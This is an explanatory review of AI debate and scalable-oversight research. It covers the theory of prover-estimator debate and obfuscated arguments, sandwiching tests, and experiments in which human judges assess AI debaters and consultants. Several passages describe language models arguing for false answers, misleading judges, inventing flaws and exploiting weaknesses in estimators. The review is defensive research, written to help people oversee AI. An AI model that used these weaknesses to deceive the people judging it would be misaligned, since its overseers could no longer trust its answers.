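Under the main theorem, an honest Alice receives an average payment of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how fragile her arguments are. If she sometimes lies, Bob can, with computing power comparable to hers, limit her average to roughly that amount times the share of questions she gets right. An Alice who is right half the time would get about half as much, so she does best by being right. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge's verdict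 on any one of them may still be wrong.

### The stability condition

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its parts can't add up to a large error in its conclusion. More exactly, if each part differs from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

The earlier claim about 99 papers, with 66 in support, has a ρ of about 4, which matches Bob's one-in-four chance of picking a paper that Alice was wrong about. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly wrong. Long deductions and mathematical proofs are unstable in this way, as are legal contracts in which a misplaced comma can cost millions.

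Suppose Alice has a sound 100-step argument and knows that every step is true. Bob can still claim that exactly one step is false without saying which, giving each a 99% chance of being true. He is then off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice gains just 0.01 for pointing out his error, even though his verdict on the whole argument was completely wrong. To make sure she gains overall, the rules multiply the stakes by ρ in each round, which leaves very little at stake in the early rounds. With three rounds, it takes on the order of ρ³ debates to get a useful training signal. When ρ is 100, that is a million debates. Splitting the argument into 100 parts in each of three rounds also produces a million small claims, so debate saves no work over checking them all.

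Splitting the 100 steps into halves doesn't avoid this. Each split has ρ = 2, but reaching single steps takes seven rounds, so the factors multiply to 2⁷ = 128.

An honest Alice who has only a fragile argument will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They suggest debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Their example is a large program, where Alice can offer many tests as evidence even if nobody can say exactly where a bug would be.

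Barnes thinks this leaves the original problem unsolved. She commented on the post that the protocol doesn't deal with the examples from 2020 and that the paper's title is a bit misleading. The difficulty had always been to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge can already keep out the dishonest ones by rejecting both kinds. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol is still an advance for robust arguments, because Bob can defeat a false one without finding its flaw.

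A better protocol may not be able to remove the restriction. Li and colleagues, whose protocol also excludes fragile arguments, proved a lower bound. If every stage of an argument has a fragility of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need at least

(1 − 2e) × ρ^d

judgements to be right with probability 1 − e. For 95% accuracy over three rounds, that means 58 judgements when ρ is 4 and 900,000 when ρ is 100. The bound applies as long as the debaters and the judge can only ask what a person would say about a claim, and can't use knowledge of how people arrive at their judgements. Li and colleagues see relaxing this assumption as one way forward, but they doubt that anyone could examine human judgement as though it were computer code.

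### What remains unproved

The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each claim's overall probability instead. Three co-authors found and fixed the error.

Even the corrected theorem doesn't show how to train a good Bob. The proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly adjusting his estimates towards the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers. The proof shows that a fairly small program could play Bob well, but not that training would find one. Lechner and colleagues raised the same objection to debate theory in general.

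That program may also be impractically large. The proof's estimate of its size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten parts and about 10⁸⁹ for the 99 papers in the earlier example. Bob may need a far smaller program in practice, particularly when the parts are similar, like votes in a majority. But the theorem's guarantee is practical only when each round has few parts, and the most robust arguments often have many.

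Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Independent evidence helps, but the judge would need some reason to believe it is independent, since three studies that use the same faulty data are not three separate reasons to accept a conclusion.

### A test with trained models

The papers that introduced the two protocols contain proofs but no experiments with models or people. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, on claims about QuALITY passages. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge. They updated Bob's model every round and Alice's every fifth round, so that Bob's model could adapt to Alice's strategy before it changed.

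The training failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that this happened because the protocol's incentives didn't match what models can learn through gradient-based training, and that small scale alone doesn't explain it.

Their experiment doesn't establish this. Before any training, the model playing Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which suggests that the task was too hard for it. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match the judge's verdicts on individual claims, instead of using the reward in the protocol. They took a majority vote over repeated checks of the final claim to reflect the stability condition. That makes the last verdict more reliable but doesn't make Alice's argument less fragile. The result shows that the protocol is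 hard to get working with very small models, but not whether larger ones would learn it.

A test with people would need to be large and careful enough to detect obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to do this. He hoped for more studies with human participants and for datasets built to expose the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She would check whether they reach the right answer very reliably, because a debate method can beat a control condition by a statistically significant margin while judges are still wrong much of the time.

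## How oversight methods are tested against human baselines

Experimenters need questions that a judge can't answer well alone to test whether debate helps. It's also useful to know how well people with the relevant knowledge would answer them, because human baselines show how much an oversight method improves its judges' answers.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a design for such tests. Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, started from GPT-3, an early language model. Its training data included a great deal of medical text, but when someone asked it about an illness, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people who understood less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

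Cotra proposed practising oversight on tasks where the AI system knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the system without the experts' help, and the experimenter compares the result with what the experts would accept. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the system's ability lies between those of the two groups. In one of her examples, people who can't program supervise a model that writes short functions. In another, people who speak only English or only French supervise a model that translates between the two languages.

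The experts must not take part until the end of the test, because oversight is meant for questions where nobody will be available to say that a method has failed. The judges therefore have to decide for themselves when they can trust the method.

Experimenters can also create the less knowledgeable group by giving capable people too little time or hiding a text from them. This is cheaper than recruiting surgeons and non-surgeons, but it may make the judge's job easier. A judge can check a quotation from a story they haven't read, but may not understand evidence about surgery if they have never studied it.

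Sandwiching stops being possible when no experts know more than the system. Cotra expects that a method that has worked in many fields, and for people at many levels of knowledge, would probably keep working when a model becomes slightly better than the best people. One reader of her post was less hopeful, because business owners who know no law have long had to rely on lawyers who don't know exactly what the owners want. The reader thought people still had no good solution to that problem.

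### The experiment by Bowman and colleagues

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version of sandwiching at the AI company Anthropic. In their oversight method, people chatted with a language model however they liked and then answered a multiple-choice question with four options.

The questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions on many school, university and professional subjects, and from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. QuALITY stories take 15–30 minutes to read, but the researchers allowed only five minutes per question, so people had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each test, answering 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

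| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about 10 points or more above what either they or the model scored alone. The weighted vote, which gave confident people more influence, scored higher still. The MMLU expert figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would score, since nobody had tested one, while the QuALITY figure comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

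The researchers also removed the best unaided performer from each test's group of five, because those two people had outscored the model and so didn't fit the design. The averages therefore cover four people per test. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helps them learn when to trust the model, but this feedback isn't available to someone judging questions with no known answer.

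Bowman and colleagues didn't think the method was safe enough for high-stakes use. The group's vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but about one in five of those answers was wrong.

### How much of the gap a method closes

A gain of 18 points means more when the experts are 20 points ahead than when they are 40 points ahead. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the performance gap recovered:

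(method − weak) / (strong − weak)

"Weak" is usually the judges' unaided accuracy, and "strong" is the accuracy of experts, meaning people with full knowledge or full access to the evidence. For the average participant on MMLU, this gives (75.4 − 57.2)/(90.0 − 57.2), or 55%. A method that raises judges to the experts' level scores 100%, and one that makes them less accurate scores below zero.

The percentage of the gap recovered depends heavily on which two scores define the gap. On QuALITY, the average participant recovered 63% of the gap, but the group vote recovered 83% of the gap between unaided voters and experts. When the lower score is the best result from the model alone, the average participant recovered only 40% on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. The percentage is also unstable when the gap is small. If experts score just two points above the judges, a one-point gain counts as 50%, although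 it could easily be chance.

### Answering what you know and deferring otherwise

People can beat a model without being able to judge its answers, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Confirmation Bias* that this explained some of the gain on MMLU, so they examined the conversations from the 2022 experiment.

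Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong answers, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had been the main source of the gain, one might expect longer conversations to help. However, people probably talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that talking did harm.

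A rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Suppose people know some answers for certain and guess among four options otherwise. To score 57%, they would have to know 43% of the answers, because guessing on the other 57% adds 14 points. If they instead accept the model's answer on that 57%, and the model gets 57% of those right, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

or about 75%, which is what Bowman's participants scored. The close match is partly luck. Real people don't know exactly which of their answers are right, and the questions they can't answer are probably harder for the model too. But it shows that an 18-point gain is possible without anyone finding a single flaw in the model's reasoning.

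This strategy's advantage over the model is k × (1 − m), where k is the share of answers people know and m is the model's accuracy. If people know 43% of the answers, the advantage is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time and 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. The advantage is zero on questions where people know none of the answers, which is where they most need oversight.

The explanation doesn't fit QuALITY, where participants hadn't read the stories and so had few answers of their own. Recchia and colleagues found no significant link there between conversation length and answer accuracy. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text. Looking up quotations does check the model's answer, but it works because the judge can look at the evidence.

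### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own tests, with questions on topics chosen so that people would know little about them: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly 75% of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them first read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued for each answer without replies. Before any help, people were right 55% of the time. With the chat alone they reached 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who also read the debates reached 73%. This was not significantly different from the model's score, nor was it clearly better than chatting alone.

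Recchia, Mangat and colleagues released the extended version of the paper as *Confirmation bias* in 2025, and its results show where people went wrong. The model answered 192 of the 768 questions incorrectly, and people got 72 of those right. But their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have overruled the model on about 100 questions that it had right, which outweighed the mistakes they caught.

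Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. In 20 of the 72 correct answers, the model had argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Looking for contradictions may not work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

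Participants in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up, so the second experiment allowed more time and online research. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks for about $840 or more. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

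The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, so the list made no significant difference. Accepting every answer from GPT-4, with no research, would have scored 75%.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what someone already believes. Many participants found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for its answer. One said they leaned towards its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The lists of suggested questions didn't help much, since specialists thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

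These results are weak evidence of how full debates would perform, because the one-turn debates had no rebuttals and the second experiment had no debate. They do show that even well-paid people with time and a search engine can do no better than if they had simply trusted the model.

### What debate has to beat

Whether a method looks successful depends on the comparison. Suppose an adviser would choose the right answer to 90% of a set of two-choice questions. The table lists four comparisons and how accurate a completely trusting judge would be in each.

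| Comparison | What happens | Accuracy of a trusting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge answers without an adviser | Depends on the judge |
| Assigned consultancy | The experimenter makes the adviser argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time | 50% |
| Open consultancy | The adviser picks an answer and argues for it | 90% |
| Plain deference | The experimenter takes the adviser's answer without asking a judge | 90% |

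Many experiments have compared debate with assigned consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that assigned consultancy is too easy to beat. In a debate, the judge always hears an argument for the right answer, while in assigned consultancy, half the time the judge hears only an argument for the wrong one. If debate wins, that shows hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one, but it doesn't show that debate is the best method available.

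A judge working alone can also be a weak baseline. When the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, any method that lets them quote it gives the judge more information. A more demanding test would compare debate with two advisers who each argue for one answer but never reply to each other. The judge would hear both sides with either method, so any difference in accuracy would come from the replies.

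Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, where a person asks one model a question and decides whether to believe it. When Recchia and colleagues published their paper, they knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They recommend open consultancy as a standard comparison. They also suggest telling judges the model's answer before a debate begins, since real judges will often know or guess it, which may bias them.

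The original 2024 proposal for open consultancy required training the adviser to be convincing, which can make open consultancy harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues didn't train their adviser this way, so their figures of 69% and 74% may understate how misleading an open consultant could become.

In open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to argue for, today's models usually choose the right one, but a future model might not. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who always believed it would score above 90% on those problems while providing no oversight. Open consultancy also produces few wrong answers to study, only ten from 100 questions if the model is 90% accurate. Assigned consultancy, where the model is told which answer to argue for, produces enough of them and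 shows what happens when an adviser tries to mislead.

A debate experiment should therefore report both kinds of consultancy, as well as plain deference. The choice of baseline matters a lot for the one-turn debates, where accuracy was 73%. If experts would score 100%, the debates closed 40% of the gap between unaided judges, who scored 55%, and experts. But people would have scored 75% by trusting the model, and measured from that baseline, the debates closed −8% of the gap.

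### Accuracy, confidence and false acceptance

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge reaches the right verdict. It counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, and a judge who catches no errors can still score high. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who accepts all 100 answers is 90% accurate. Another judge, who accepts 80 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, is 87% accurate despite catching 7 of the 10 errors.

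The two judges differ in their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers a judge accepts, which is 100% for the trusting judge and 30% for the other. A judge could reduce this rate to zero by rejecting every answer, so experimenters also need to report how many right answers the judge rejects.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse mathematically the trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. A person checks one detail of a claim at a time and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of exposing a false claim and a 2% chance of rejecting a true one through human error. If the checks are independent, ten of them let through 11% of false claims and 82% of true ones, while twenty let through 1% of false claims and 67% of true ones. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on false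 acceptance that hold regardless of the model's output. However, someone has to know how likely each check is to expose a false claim, which is easy for randomly chosen entries in a timetable but hard for a legal argument.

Calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when they are 80% confident. Bowman and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With the model's help, people answered MMLU questions more accurately but were more often overconfident, and their average calibration error rose from 6 to 12 percentage points. On QuALITY, the error fell from 17 to 7 points.

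A judge can be well calibrated without being able to detect errors. If a model is right 75% of the time and a judge reports 75% confidence in every answer, the judge is perfectly calibrated, but the confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

For training, it also matters whether an AI system earns more by telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this with the agent score difference:

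log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the system argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the system argues for that instead. If the judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of p_true and p_false is 0.29, so the system does better by being honest. A judge who believes everything assigns a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero however often the system is right.

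The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a variant of the formula that equals twice the difference between the two probabilities. That difference was about 0.7 in favour of honesty in debates, 0.62 for the judge alone, and only 0.14–0.18 for consultancy in which the judge could ask questions. This suggests that talking to a single adviser made this judge easier to mislead.

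The advantage over the judge alone was small, and the researchers meant the experiment mainly to demonstrate the benchmark. It had one judge, easy problems and models that lied because the researchers told them to. A model that had learned through training to deceive might be better at it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge may reject a wrong answer because a critic invented a flaw in it. All the measures above count the verdict as correct, but rewarding the critic teaches it to invent more flaws. To detect this, experimenters need to know where the real errors are.

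*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for testing oversight methods, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. Each contains long worked answers that experts have either approved or marked with the location or nature of the errors. The researchers tested whether leading models from 2024 and 2025 could tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, and whether they could find the error.

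The table compares the best model's result on each task with that of human experts. The verdict score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sound answers the judge recognised with the share of the judge's "sound" verdicts that were correct.

| Material | Verdict: model / experts | Right error found: model / experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
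| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for wrong reasons | not reported | 40% / 26% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 / 0.94 | 82% / 85% |

Models that gave accurate verdicts didn't always give good explanations. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the error. Faulty arguments for a correct conclusion were especially hard to judge, perhaps because a judge who already agrees with the conclusion has little reason to examine them closely.

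If the errors in a debate experiment were marked, researchers could check whether the winning debater had pointed to a real flaw. This would also help them interpret a fall in accuracy on harder questions. If debaters still point to real flaws, the judges may just be struggling to follow. But if debaters increasingly win by inventing flaws, training on the verdicts would reward dishonesty, and the method would need to change before anyone relied on it.

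The human figures in the table are not directly comparable, because the medical baseline is one clinician's performance and the surgery baseline is a majority vote of three. Recchia and colleagues had no human baseline for finding errors in science and mathematics, so they used the AI model o3 instead and gave it the correct solution to compare with the flawed one. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, but experts may describe the same error differently or notice different errors in the same argument. The human experts' score of 26% may therefore reflect their disagreements as much as their skill, and it would be a poor expert ceiling for a test of debate.

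## Experiments with human judges

A debate experiment needs debaters who know more than the judge. Many researchers create this gap with QuALITY, the reading test with long stories, by limiting how much of each story the judge can read. Differences in how strictly they limited the judge's reading explain much of why the early experiments failed and the later ones succeeded.

### Arguments that didn't help

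Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, enough time to look something up but not to read it all.

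Workers did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the extracts. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not clearly help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. The writers also worked independently, so neither pointed out the faults in the other's argument, which is the main purpose of a debate.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals. They kept the better half of 32 trial judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment, with the option to abstain. With only the story and the extracts, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically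 significant, and it shrank when the scoring gave judges more reason to abstain. Poorly written arguments probably don't explain the result, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

This was a demanding test because judges in the control condition could search the story and already had selected extracts from it, which left little for the arguments to add.

### Hiding the story

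*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a hidden-information setting, in which the debaters could read the whole story but the judge saw only the parts they quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could choose misleading ones but not invent them. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, which is close to guessing.

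The debaters were people standing in for a capable AI system. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team, and they took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. In the comparison, assigned consultancy, a single consultant had twice the space and argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, and received the score

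log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and answered 50% would score −1. Being 95% sure and right scores about −0.1 before the deduction for extra rounds, while being 95% sure and wrong scores −4.3.

The researchers also ran both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

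| Method | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04), and they saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimated that experts could score at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. If unaided judges would score 50%, debate closed 80% of the gap between them and the experts, and consultancy closed 56%. Human debate was also the only method with a higher average score than a judge would get by immediately answering 50%. Judges of human consultants were right three times out of four, but they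 were too often confident when they were wrong.

The experiments with GPT-4 showed no such difference, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of consultancies where it defended the wrong one, compared with 74% where it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

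Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people therefore seemed to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate will become more useful as AI systems learn to argue. The evidence for the trend is thin, because it rests on two levels of skill and neither change is statistically significant by itself. The timing also weakens the evidence, because debates began in February 2023 but consultancy started in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, by which time some participants had changed.

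The researchers also studied the judges' errors. In 46% of the wrong verdicts from human debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply. In consultancy, the most common problem, found in 52% of wrong verdicts, was that the judge couldn't get the consultant to reveal the decisive passage they were hiding.

### Language models as debaters

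Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

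Khan and colleagues selected 21 human judges from 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. They did not use the correct answers to make the selection. The judges had several weeks of practice. People answering unaided were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with assigned consultancy and 88% with debate. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the finished debate.

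In an earlier study, people who could read the stories without a time limit got 89% on hard QuALITY questions. If that score is the ceiling, debate recovered 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly, so the ceiling for those questions is probably higher. If it were 100%, debate would have recovered 70% of the gap.

High confidence was a useful sign that a verdict was right. About two-thirds of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

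However, a language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly in the tests with AI judges. Anyone who simply accepted such a model's own answer would probably have been right more often than the people who judged debates.

Khan and colleagues also measured how the debaters' persuasiveness affected accuracy. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of four language models and gave each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first is expected to win with probability

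1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The researchers then had each version debate a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because the more persuasive versions had a larger advantage when they argued for the truth. In consultancy, the reverse happened, and more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

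The judges in these comparisons were AI models, so the effect on people is inferred. The debaters' training had also encouraged honesty, which may have made them better at defending true answers than false ones. Khan and colleagues leave open whether a model that had learned to deceive would show the same pattern.

### Why the later experiments succeeded

All these experiments used quotations from the story, but they differed in which judges saw them. Parrish and colleagues showed quotations to judges with and without arguments, so they measured what the arguments added. Khan's unaided judges saw no quotations, so the rise from 60% to 88% includes the effect of the quotations, which Parrish had found helpful on their own. The comparison with consultancy is fairer because consultants could quote too, and debate beat consultancy by 10 points in both later studies.

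Hiding the story also left more room for improvement. Parrish's judges were already right about 75% of the time without the arguments, while Michael's started near 50%. The length of the debates probably mattered less. Michael's human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, only slightly more than the two rounds that had not helped Parrish's judges, though results from judges who stopped after one round show that a chance to reply helps.

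The later judges also had more practice, and Michael's debaters had debated competitively. Because so much changed at once, these experiments can't show how much each change contributed. But Khan and colleagues think checkable evidence is essential. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Judges who already have an opinion

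In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges first marked claims as true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges then went through three rounds of debate or assigned consultancy with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, and answered again.

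| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate had its largest advantage over consultancy among people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream participants and sceptics, but the advantage was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy made that group less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's final lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

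Judges tended to follow the consultant. They answered correctly in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. If the consultant had instead chosen its own side, been right 90% of the time, and persuaded judges just as well, they would have scored about 79%, well above the 70% they reached with debate. Debate would do better only if the consultant was right less than about 70% of the time.

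Debate made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the debate score and much better than the consultancy score.

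### A test with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used specialist subjects on which people were likely to hold weaker opinions. The ten topics included nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic had ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the country supported research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Whoever defended the false statement had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

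Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool to certify their evidence. The researchers relied on the model knowing more than the participants, who were told not to look anything up. Each participant chose a statement before and after the debate.

In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group's improvement is real, but 57.6% is a poor score on a question with two options. With 92 people in the group, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so the score isn't clearly better than guessing at random.

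One group also started at 41% accuracy and the other at 51%, so the first had more mistakes to correct. Counting what happened to right and wrong answers separately accounts for this. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before a group discussion, so their answers can be included too.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
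|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

Together, the three debate groups gained about 10 points, so the main group's 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. Their combined final score was 58.6%, with an interval of 53% to 64% that excludes chance.

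Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. But they abandoned only 16% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that, at every level of initial confidence, people were less likely to give up a right answer after a debate than after a consultancy, while the two methods didn't differ significantly in how often people corrected wrong ones. Having an opponent present seems to protect people from a dishonest adviser more than it teaches them new facts.

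Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger rise than in the main debate group.

Carro and colleagues claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards, a score not significantly above chance. The researchers note that this is almost the same as the main group's 57.6%, but the uncertainty in that comparison is about 14 points either way. The benefit may carry over, but the experiment was too small to show it.

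No group simply answered the same question twice, so some of the changes may have come from people thinking again. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialists checked them.

### Verdicts by groups of people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the fact, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority vote as its verdict. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant.

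Most of the voting result follows from arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

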